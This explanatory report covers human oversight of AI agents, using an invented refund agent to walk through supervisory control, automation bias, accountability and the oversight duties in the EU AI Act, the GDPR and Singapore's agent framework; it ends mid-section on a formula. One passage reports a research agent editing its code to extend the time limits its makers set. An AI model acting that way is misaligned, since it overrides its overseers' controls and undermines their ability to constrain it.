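# Human Oversight of AI Agents: Supervision, Technical Controls and Accountability

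## What human oversight of an AI agent is

Human oversight of an AI agent means that people watch what the agent does, judge whether it is right, and can change or stop it. An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal, plans steps towards it and carries them out through tools such as files, websites or payment systems. Unlike a chatbot that only produces text, an agent can move money or delete a file by mistake. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and companies that sell agents also promise it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) recounts that when OpenAI announced an "agent mode" for ChatGPT in 2025, the company told users that they were always in control, because the agent would ask permission before consequential actions and they could interrupt it at any point.

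Some people treat human oversight as a technical requirement, which a system meets by having features such as an approval button, a log and a stop function. Others treat it as supervision, a job for named people who have the knowledge, time and authority to act and who must report what they find. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the second view. It defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. An organisation has to appoint and train people for this work, and it often divides the work among several roles. For example, an operator watches single outputs, an expert reviews borderline cases, and developers follow the system's behaviour over months.

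In an invented example that helps to compare the two, a retailer uses an agent to handle refund requests. The agent decides 1,000 requests a day and gets 20 wrong, with some refunds wrongly paid and others wrongly refused. The company that built the agent and put it on the market is the developer (in EU law, the "provider"). The retailer, which uses the agent in its own work, is the deployer. The employee who runs or watches the agent from day to day is the operator. A subject-matter expert knows the returns policy, consumer law and the usual frauds well enough to judge whether a decision is right. A reviewer is anyone, operator or expert, whose job is to accept or reject the agent's decisions.

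"Operator" has other meanings elsewhere. In the AI Act, it is a collective term for organisations with legal duties, including providers and deployers. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) also uses it for bodies with obligations rather than for the person at the screen. In Anthropic's documents about Claude, an operator is a business that builds a product on the model. In 2025 OpenAI released an agent named Operator.

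### How an agent turns a goal into actions

An agent combines a large language model with what Passi and Singh call an action layer, the software that lets the model use tools. A user states a goal in ordinary language. The model interprets the goal and breaks it into steps, and the action layer carries them out. When a step fails or turns up something unexpected, the model revises the plan and continues. The agent ends by producing a result and, usually, a trace of what it did.

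Suppose the retailer's goal is "settle refund requests according to our returns policy", and a customer writes that a coat arrived torn. The model classifies this as a damage claim. It plans to find the order, check the delivery date, examine the customer's photograph, compare the case with the policy and then pay or refuse. The action layer queries the order database and, if the refund is approved, instructs the payment system. The agent also decides questions that nobody at the retailer answered beforehand, such as how large a tear counts as damage, or whether to look for earlier refunds to the same person.

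For this reason, Passi and Singh argue that users of an agent delegate discretion as well as action. A driver who follows a navigation app hands over one task, but a retailer that uses a refund agent also hands over the judgement about how to do the task. Passi and Singh call the distance between what a user asks for and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". Errors can occur both when the agent turns the goal into a plan and when it carries out the plan. One of their examples is the AI Scientist, a research agent from the company Sakana AI. When some experiments exceeded the time limits its makers had set, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limits instead of making the experiments run faster.

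The same kind of fault can go unnoticed when the result is correct. In a computational biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did fieldwork, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted range, and the researchers found the fault only when they reviewed the agent's steps. A refund agent that paid every small claim without opening the photograph would also be right most of the time. Someone who checked only its results would have no reason to object until a fraudster discovered the pattern.

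### Supervisory control

The problem of directing a machine that works out the details for itself is older than AI agents. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied it in aircraft, power plants and undersea vehicles under the name supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) traces the term to an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. The more capable the staff, the less the manager needs to take part. In the simplest case of supervisory control, a lift operator sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the doors.

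The 1984 report divides the supervisor's work into five functions. It calls the second one "instructing"; "teaching" is Sheridan's more usual word.

| Function | What the supervisor does | With the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Decides what the automation should do, and when it should stop | A manager decides that the agent may settle claims up to €200 and must pass larger ones to staff |
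| Teach | Turns the plan into instructions for the computer | The operator writes the returns policy into the agent's instructions and sets the payment limit |
| Monitor | Watches normal running and makes small adjustments | The operator follows the share of claims the agent pays and reads a sample of cases |
| Intervene | Breaks into the automatic process to stop a task, start another or take over by hand | The operator halts payments after one customer receives three refunds in a day, and settles those claims personally |
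| Learn | Draws from experience what will improve the next plan | The team traces the week's wrong refunds to their causes and rewrites the instructions |

The functions form loops that run at different speeds. Monitoring and adjusting are almost continuous, intervening leads back to new instructions after a longer interval, and learning feeds into planning more slowly still. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984), another report from the same year, lists six functions because it treats discovering that the automation has failed or finished as a separate step between monitoring and intervening. For the refund agent, this is the hard step because the 20 wrong decisions look like the 980 right ones on an operator's screen.

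Sheridan and Hennessy also assumed that a supervisor cannot be aware of everything that happens in a complex system. They concluded that the system should supply the information a decision requires and no more, present it in the most understandable form, draw attention to conditions that may call for action, and suggest what could be done or what would follow from each choice. Supervision in this tradition therefore places demands on designers as well as staff.

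Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Work Behind Delegation* that Sheridan's machines largely carried out goals and instructions specified by people, whereas a coding agent has much more freedom in how it does a task. They watched 19 experienced software developers supervise agents on their own projects and asked each to draw the process as a diagram. The result has seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets. Teaching now comes mostly after review, as correction, and "update assets" means storing repeated guidance so that the agent can reuse it. The sample is small and comes from one occupation. The participants also saw Sheridan's framework before they drew their own, which may have made their diagrams more like his.

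Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, divide an agent's run into three phases, each with its own oversight functions: specification (planning and teaching), action (monitoring and intervening) and inspection (learning). A more basic difficulty is that closely monitoring an agent while it acts defeats the purpose of using one, since a person who checks every step might as well do the work. Monitoring is also the function that people perform worst over long periods, because their attention drifts and they get used to oddities. Baum and colleagues conclude that most of the useful work moves to before and after the agent acts. Passi and Singh call the resulting practices steering (before the agent acts), monitoring (while it acts) and auditing (afterwards).

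Baum and colleagues also see a limit to the analogy with staff. A manager can ask an employee whether they understand why a rule matters, and correct a misunderstanding in conversation. Employees also learn a great deal on the job that nobody writes down. An experienced refund clerk may know that the shop would rather lose €15 than argue with someone who has been a customer for ten years. An agent doesn't learn this way, so the retailer has to put that preference into the instructions, in a form that someone can later check against what the agent did.

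### Oversight and control

Writers on AI policy often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably, but Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish them in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. Control is part of running the system, happens before or during operation, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of management and policy, and aims to detect failures, repair them or create incentives to avoid them. The two depend on each other, and oversight can prevent harm only when it has some control to act through. For example, if an alarm reports a burst of unusual refunds, someone must be able to halt the payments.

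A payment limit in the retailer's software is a technical control. An approval prompt, which is a request for a person to allow one action before the agent takes it, is a human control. A monthly audit of past refunds and a customer's right to have a person review a refusal are both forms of oversight. Oversight after the fact is enough on its own only where the retailer can undo the damage at a tolerable cost. The retailer can pay a refund late and apologize, but recovering money from a fraudster is much harder.

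Manheim and Homewood use "supervision" to cover both oversight and control, which is broader than supervision as a job. They also separate the two more strictly than the AI Act does. Under the Act, human oversight takes place while the system is in use and includes the power to stop it or override its output, which Manheim and Homewood would class as partly control. They admit that the line between oversight and control can move. On a factory line with a human quality inspector, management can describe the inspector as overseeing an automated process, or treat the machine and the inspector as a single system. The work is the same either way, but the choice can affect how management runs and documents the system, so Manheim and Homewood ask for a plain statement of what the supervision is for and how it achieves that. An auditor needs to know when the reviewer sees a case and what the reviewer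 can still change, and a retailer that reports only "human oversight: yes" has provided neither.

### In the loop and on the loop

The "loop" in these two expressions is the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a seminar report edited by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg defines a human in the loop as a person who approves the AI system's output, and a human on the loop as a person who monitors the system's decisions and can intervene.

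With a human in the loop, the retailer's agent raises 1,000 approval prompts a day, which would give a single reviewer working eight hours without a break 29 seconds for each. With a human on the loop, the agent pays without waiting for approval while the operator watches. This leaves more time for doubtful cases, but a wrong payment may go out before anyone looks. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) covers both dangers in its warning that a person in the loop provides no meaningful control if they receive the wrong evidence or arrive after the change that matters.

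Neither term describes how well the arrangement works. Manheim and Homewood observe that some systems include a person only to meet a formal requirement and are not designed to let that person's judgement affect the outcome. On-the-loop monitoring has been used for longer in aviation, medical infusion pumps and industrial robots, where miscommunication and alert fatigue (ignoring alarms after too many of them) can also lead to failures. Baum and colleagues add that both models were developed around systems with identifiable decision points, whereas an agent takes many small actions whose effects add up. The refund agent is an easy case in this respect, because every request ends in a payment or a refusal that a person could approve. But the earlier choices that settle the outcome, such as which records to open, have no natural point at which to pause for approval.

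### Automation bias

A person in either position is prone to what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to stop looking for problems the machine has not flagged, even when other evidence should prompt doubt. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the formal definition from Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

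The bias produces two kinds of error, which the psychologist Linda Skitka described in a report to NASA (Skitka, in *Automation*). An omission error happens when people miss a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. For example, if the refund agent marks suspicious claims for review but leaves a forged receipt unmarked, an operator who looks only at marked claims will miss it. A commission error happens when people follow a wrong directive without checking it, or despite contrary evidence. For example, a reviewer might confirm the agent's recommendation to refuse a claim as "undamaged" even though the photograph beside it shows a torn sleeve. In Skitka's simulated flights, students with an automated monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to report, while students without one missed 0.18. Those with the monitor also followed an average of 3.92 of its six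 wrong directives.

A reviewer with no other information does well to agree with the refund agent, which is right 98 times in 100. Trust becomes a bias when the reviewer agrees even though the file contains a reason not to. The AI Act names this automation bias and describes it as "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" of a system. Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU law that names a cognitive bias, and they call this definition legally convenient but scientifically simplified. It fits errors of commission better than errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, so there was no output to rely on.

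### Accountability, liability and blame

Oversight concerns what happens to the agent's work, while accountability concerns who must explain it. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, an article about the institutions of the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, which may be a superior, a court or a parliament. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. At the retailer, the head of customer service might have to explain to the directors why the agent paid the same fraudster for a month.

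Publishing information falls short of this, because transparency does not guarantee that any particular body will examine the information. A complete log of the agent's actions may go unread. *When Agents Act Unwatched* draws a related distinction between the rules for when an agent may proceed, pause or ask, and the arrangements that determine who authorised an act, what record makes it reviewable and who may question it. For example, approving a refund determines whether it goes out, but not whether the reviewer, the manager who wrote the policy or the developer should explain it if it was wrong.

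Legal liability is narrower, because it covers only a legal obligation to compensate someone or bear a penalty. The consequences in Bovens's definition can include a fine or a civil remedy, but also a damaged reputation or a call to resign. An ombudsman, for example, often has no formal power to punish anyone. The retailer may owe a customer money even if no employee did anything wrong, and may pay it without explaining anything to anyone.

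Blame is a judgement that someone is at fault. A forum can hear an account and approve of it, and Bovens chose the neutral word "consequences" partly because forums sometimes reward the people who appear before them. People can also be blamed without being asked for an explanation. Sometimes the person blamed had little power to prevent the failure, a position the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

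### A technical requirement or a job

There is a good case for treating oversight as a technical requirement. A rule that every agent must have a stop function is the same for every company, an inspector can check compliance in minutes, and a regulator can penalise companies that do not comply. Technical controls can also do things that people cannot. A payment limit applies as strictly to the thousandth request of the day as to the first, and some processes, such as fuel injection in a car engine, run too fast for any person to supervise directly. Human supervisors also need these controls, because they cannot stop an agent that lacks a stop function.

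An agent may have oversight features that nobody is in a position to use. Passi and Singh point out that a pause button doesn't help unless the user can tell what the agent has done and when to pause it. They list four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour, and timely intervention. In the agents they observed, builders had concentrated on intervention and neglected knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent did, and partly because the market rewards agents that finish work without interruptions. These findings come from fieldwork and a review of existing products, so they describe a tendency without measuring how common it is. Gaube and colleagues, drawing on the literature, similarly argue that people can intervene only if they understand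 enough to recognise that action is needed and have the power to take it. They add that an organisation has only an illusion of control when it gives people the responsibility without the power.

Supervision is hard to verify, which weakens it as a standard. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) argues that oversight is a matter of degree, and that an organisation does not secure it by keeping a person nominally in the loop. The degree of oversight is harder to inspect and enforce than its presence. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) sets out possible compliance tests, from simple checklists to experiments on whether oversight works in a given setting. The experiments give direct evidence of effectiveness but require considerable expertise in research methods. Manheim and Homewood would require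 a developer or deployer to argue, for each risk, that its method of supervision is sufficient, and would not accept the presence of a human in the loop as an argument.

The two standards can differ widely. For example, a customer asks a retailer for a €180 refund for a coat that arrived torn. The retailer already refunded this coat two weeks ago, after a request from a different email address, but the agent misses the earlier payment and proposes to pay again.

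In the first version of the process, a box on the reviewer's screen reads "Refund €180? Approve / Decline." The reviewer sees the amount and the order number, has 29 seconds to decide, and must write to a manager to justify any refusal. The reviewer approves, but had little choice, because nothing in the box indicated a problem and refusing took more work.

In the second version the box is the same, but the reviewer has been trained in common refund frauds and can open the case file, which lists earlier payments for the same item. The reviewer has several minutes for the case and may decline without asking anyone. A competent reviewer will probably find the earlier refund, decline the payment and report the fault, so that the operator can instruct the agent to search by item as well as by email address. Even this reviewer may miss the earlier refund if they are tired or trust the agent too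 much. An inspector with a checklist would give both versions the same mark, since each has an approval button and a log with a human reviewer's name. To tell them apart, the inspector would have to look at the training, the case file, the time allowed and what happens to a reviewer who declines a payment.

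## Decide what the developer builds in and what the deployer organises

To catch the second refund for the torn coat, a reviewer depends on both the developer and the retailer. The developer has to build the case file, because a retailer can rarely add one to software it has bought. Only the retailer can give the reviewer time to read the file and permission to decline the refund. The EU's AI Act divides human oversight similarly. Article 14 sets out what the developer must build in or recommend, and Article 26 sets out what the deployer must organise. Both articles apply only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

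### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on toys and medical devices. It can also be high-risk because it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education, credit scoring or law enforcement. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a European Commission estimate that 5 to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

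Annex III does not list retail refunds, so the retailer's agent is probably outside the high-risk class. It could become high-risk if the retailer gave it another job, such as rating the employees who review refunds or deciding which customers qualify for credit.

A company cannot avoid the high-risk class simply by having a person approve the system's output. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system?* (2026), a legal blog article, reports the European Commission's view that a system's risk class stays the same whether or not people take part in the decision. That view comes from the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), published in May. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

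The human role does matter for one exemption. A system with an Annex III purpose can avoid the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for example because it checks an assessment a person has already completed and is not meant to replace or influence that assessment without proper human review. The developer makes this judgement, and no authority reviews it before the system goes on sale. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that people may rely too heavily even on a system that is only meant to support them, and that the exemption contains no standard for verifying that the person really decided.

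### Article 14: the developer's part

The European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use (14(1)). The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the developer could reasonably foresee (14(2)). These risks do not include the deployer's own financial losses. If Article 14 applied to the refund agent, oversight would have to address a pattern of refusing customers with foreign names, but not money lost to a fraudster.

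Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The developer builds some measures into the system before it goes on the market, where technically feasible, and identifies others in advance for the deployer to carry out. A payment limit would be built in, while a rule that a trained person reads 50 refused claims a day would be a measure for the retailer. The Act allows the developer to rely on "either one or both" kinds, so a developer could leave a great deal to the deployer, provided the system still gives overseers the abilities listed in Article 14(4).

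Those abilities apply "as appropriate and proportionate". People assigned to oversee the system must be able to:

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies. The refund agent's developer would have to disclose, for example, that the agent looks for earlier refunds by email address and not by item.
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a person's decision.
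- (c) interpret the output correctly. A reviewer who sees "90% confident" beside a refusal needs to know what the 90% measures.
- (d) decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The last two take more design work for an agent than for a system that only recommends. A reviewer can simply disregard a recommendation, but an agent may already have sent the money, so the developer would need to delay payments or provide a way to recall them. If the refund agent halts after paying a customer but before recording the payment, it may pay again when it restarts. A safe stop would complete or cancel the payment in progress and hold the rest of the queue.

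Awareness and understanding are harder to inspect than a stop button. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) cites effective human oversight as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance tests cannot easily address.

Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. No other part of Article 14 sets a minimum number of reviewers. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it is disproportionate under EU or national law, so people can lose this protection in some of the settings where a false match would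 do the most harm.

The word "separately" in Article 14(5) leaves some room for interpretation. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor's paper on human oversight, describes two ways to organise a double check. In a sequential check, a second person reviews the first person's decision. In a parallel check, two people judge the case without knowing each other's answer, which keeps the first judgement from influencing the second. A parallel check fits the wording better.

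### Article 26: the deployer's part

Article 26(2), as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act does not define these terms. At the retailer, competence would mean knowing the returns policy and consumer law, and training would cover the ways this agent fails. Authority would let the reviewer decline a payment without asking a manager. Support would include enough time for each case and someone to consult about difficult ones.

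A Polish case in the EDPS paper illustrates why formal authority to override a system is not enough. Between 2014 and 2019, public employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could override the algorithm, but they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. The display also made it hard to judge whether a classification was right. The developer could have improved the display, but the workload and the managers' attitude were matters for the employment service.

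The EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues. The operator must have a means of intervening, access to relevant information, the agency to override a decision, and intentions that fit the role. The means and the information depend largely on design, while agency and intentions depend more on the employer, whose targets shape what people try to achieve. In Robodebt, an Australian system that sent debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, staff could in theory correct the notices, but management rewarded them more for the number issued than for accuracy. A retailer that pays reviewers by the number of requests they clear would create the same problem.

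Article 26 also requires the deployer to follow the developer's instructions for use, monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed poses a risk, it must suspend use and inform the developer or distributor and the authorities. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources to carry out the oversight measures the developer has indicated.

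According to Data Protection Report, a deployer also takes on the developer's duties if it creates an agent for a high-risk purpose such as sifting CVs, puts its own brand on another company's high-risk system, or substantially modifies one. A retailer that adapted a general-purpose agent to rate its employees would have to meet Article 14 as well as Article 26.

### Dates, amendments and the missing standard

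Neither article applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, postponed both. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems with an Annex III purpose and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The law firm Cooley gives the original dates as 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, and reports that the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026.

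A high-risk system on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An agent whose developer keeps redesigning it is therefore more likely to be covered than one left unchanged. Developers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

The Omnibus left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged, but it altered several provisions around them:

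- Where EU product laws already give equal or better protection, the Commission may limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for AI in products under Section A of Annex I. Article 14 is in that range and Article 26 is not. The Commission must set out the details by 2 August 2027.
- The Commission's planned guidelines on high-risk duties must now cover Article 26 as well as Article 14.
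- When a new company takes over the developer's duties for a system, the original developer must tell it about known limitations and failure modes and give it technical access. The original developer escapes this duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.
- Article 4, on AI literacy, now requires developers and deployers to "take measures to support" their staff's knowledge of AI. They do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

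The legislators gave the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a harmonised standard on human oversight, among other subjects. If a developer follows a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) set a target of making the AI Act standards available by the end of 2026.

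The oversight standard is now a draft, numbered prEN 18229-3. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's entry for the draft, gives its publication date as 7 August 2026 and the end of the public enquiry as 7 October. Complying with a draft standard gives no presumption of conformity. According to DIN, the text is intended mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so a deployer that buys a finished system may find less in it about staffing and workload. The Commission's guidelines on Article 26 are more likely to cover those subjects.

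### Awareness without the causes

Article 14(4)(b) requires the developer to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier object that this duty does not match the causes of the bias. Psychologists have linked it to interface design, tiredness, workload, training, task difficulty and whether reviewers are held accountable for their decisions. The developer controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls most of the rest, and Article 26 does not mention the bias.

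Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that developers will treat the duty as merely one to notify reviewers. A line on the refund screen saying "This system can make mistakes" would then be enough, even if reviewers still had 29 seconds for each case. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading because Article 14(1) requires oversight to be effective, so a measure that fails to make reviewers aware of the bias would not comply. They also argue that the "competence, training and authority" in Article 26(2) should include knowledge of the bias, which would give deployers a share of the duty. This is a plausible reading of the two articles together, but no authority can enforce either before the end of 2027.

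Enforcement would be difficult in any case. One bad approval does not prove bias, since careful reviewers also make mistakes, and repeating the work as an experiment would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what reviewers had been told about the bias and check the time stamps for signs of inattention.

Sometimes nobody can say what the right decision was. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from other researchers, the developer of a hiring system promises that each group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the developer's rule. The employer may still consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on such ratios. An overseer who accepts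 the list may have deferred to the system or judged the case correctly. Refund decisions are easier to check because the reviewer can compare most of them with a written policy.

There are reasons for the legislators' restraint. Researchers do not yet agree on what causes automation bias in work with AI or how to reduce it, and a remedy that suits a radiologist may not suit a border guard. Pushing reviewers to distrust a system can also do harm. If the retailer's reviewers overturned 5% of the agent's 980 correct decisions out of suspicion, they would add 49 errors a day, more than twice the 20 they were there to catch. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's focus on this one bias may reflect a preference for human autonomy, which accepts some human error in order to keep decisions with people.

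They propose that the harmonised standards should refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including research on other biases, and should bind deployers too. Testing each oversight arrangement for the bias could be the "gold standard", though they expect little willingness to pay for it. A checklist verified by psychologists would be cheaper. Scientific uncertainty is a good argument against prescribing one remedy in law, but a weaker one against making developers and deployers show that their chosen remedy has some effect.

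### Singapore's framework for agents

Several countries outside the EU, including Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa, already require human involvement in AI-driven decisions, but in less specific terms. Singapore has instead published voluntary guidance on AI agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) issued the framework in January 2026 and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework applies to any organisation that deploys agents, whether or not the use would count as high-risk in the EU.

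The framework recommends that organisations define checkpoints at which the agent needs a person's approval. These cover high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and behaviour that is unusual for the agent, and users can add their own limits. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions, so a literal reading would send all the retailer's approved refunds to a reviewer. But the same document calls continuous human oversight of every workflow impractical at scale. It also describes requiring approval only for payments above a set amount, which would suit the retailer better.

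A case study from the Chinese technology company Tencent shows how such gradations can work. Its coding agent, CodeBuddy, reads files without asking but needs approval to edit them, and that approval expires when the session ends. Approval for a command can be permanent, but the agent must ask again if a later command of the same pattern looks suspicious.

IMDA also advises that an approval request should be short, state the risk of the action and let the person edit a complex plan as well as accept or reject it. For high-risk actions, an organisation can require a written reason for approving or rejecting, so that approval is not the easier choice. If the responsible person cannot be reached, the system should refuse the action by default.

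The framework divides duties among four groups within an organisation. Leaders decide what agents may be used for and how problems are escalated. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents, cybersecurity teams protect them, and users follow the policies and report faults. The accounting firm PwC Singapore, for example, has a named "use case owner" for an agent that drafts internal reports. That person is accountable for the agent's responsible use, while subject-matter specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it.

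IMDA relies on contracts between companies, while the AI Act relies on statutory duties. A deployer should agree terms on security, performance and data protection with its supplier and ask for features such as logs of the agent's actions. If the supplier cannot provide them, the deployer should consider another product or restrict what the agent can access. Putting the developer's duties in law helps deployers such as small retailers, which may have too little bargaining power to insist on these terms.

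The framework goes further than Article 14 by recommending regular audits of whether approvals work. Organisations can track how often reviewers override the agent, how quickly they respond and whether any reviewer's pattern differs sharply from the others'. A low override rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, but it needs to be compared with the rate a perfect reviewer would have, which for the refund agent is only 2%.

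### When a reviewed decision still counts as automated

The EDPS concludes that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, there should be a "presumption of automation by default", even if a person makes the final choice. The deployer should treat the system as though it were acting alone and apply effective oversight to it. One of the EDPS's examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to estimate whether suspects would reoffend. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the tool.

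The paper offers this as practical advice and disclaims any legal interpretation. It does not assert that recommendation systems are automated decision-making systems, and it sets no threshold for heavy reliance. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS treats the high rate as a reason to ask whether officers were exercising their own judgement, but accepts that it may reflect trust in the tool.

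The legal test is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented.

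Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but under guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company cannot avoid it by adding a token human step. The human involvement must be meaningful, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it still unclear exactly how much involvement is required, and note that an outsider can hardly ever prove that a human really made a decision.

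In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores that lenders use in loan decisions, the Court of Justice looked beyond the formal role of the person who makes the final decision. As Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling, the test is whether the final decision was decisively based on the automated one, even if that person had the power to decide otherwise. They conclude that a company could satisfy Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

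The refund agent could easily meet this test. If reviewers have 29 seconds per case and approve nearly everything, the retailer would struggle to argue that the reviewers make the decisions. It is less certain that a refund decision is significant enough for Article 22 to apply. Refusing €15 for a T-shirt probably is not, but refusing €2,000 or closing an account on suspicion of fraud might be. If the retailer relies on the contract or consent exception, the customer can still contest the decision and demand that a person intervene.

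### The refund agent's duties

Three legal duties are relevant to oversight of the refund agent as it stands. The AI literacy duty applies to the developer and the retailer. Since 2 August 2026, developers have also had to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, as the European Commission's *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* (2026) explains. This covers an agent that talks to customers. Article 22 of the GDPR binds the retailer when a decision is significant enough. The duties in Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act are only good practice for this agent, but would become binding from 2 December 2027 if the retailer gave it a high-risk purpose. Singapore's recommendations are good practice in either case.

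| Duty | Who holds it | What would prove it was met | Status for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell customers that they are dealing with AI | Developer | The notice as customers see it in the live service | Law |
| Support staff's AI literacy (AI Act, Article 4) | Developer and retailer, each for its own staff | Training material that covers refund work, and attendance records | Law |
| Involve a person meaningfully in significant decisions, or meet an exception (GDPR, Article 22) | Retailer | Case records showing what reviewers examined and when they changed the outcome; a working route for customers to contest a decision | Law, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects |
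| Explain the agent's limits and outputs (Article 14(4)(a) and (c)) | Developer | Reviewers who have read the instructions can name the kinds of case the agent gets wrong | Good practice |
| Enable awareness of automation bias (Article 14(4)(b)) | Developer; also the retailer, as Laux and Ruschemeier read the Act | Test results showing that reviewers notice wrong recommendations | Good practice |
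| Allow reviewers to override the agent and stop it safely (Article 14(4)(d) and (e)) | Developer builds the functions; retailer decides who may use them | A drill in which the operator halts the agent during a payment, and no customer loses a refund or receives it twice | Good practice |
| Appoint competent, trained and supported people with authority (Article 26(2)) | Retailer | Named appointments, the time allowed per case, and examples of reviewers declining payments without a manager's permission | Good practice |
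| Monitor the agent, keep logs for six months and suspend it if it poses a risk (Article 26(5) and (6)) | Retailer | Staff can retrieve the full record of a refund from five months ago and show who may suspend the agent | Good practice |
| Require approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions (IMDA) | Retailer sets the limits; developer supplies the function | Payment records with no refund above the limit that lacks an approval | Good practice |
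| Check whether approvals work (IMDA) | Retailer | Regular audits that compare override rates and response times with the agent's known error rate | Good practice |

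## Estimate how many errors a reviewer will catch

An override rate shows how often reviewers disagree with the refund agent, but not whether they disagree in the right cases. For that, the retailer needs two other rates. The catch rate is the share of wrong decisions that reviewers reject, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct decisions that they reject. If c is the catch rate and f the false alarm rate, the number of wrong decisions that remain each day after review is:

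20 × (1 − c) + 980 × f

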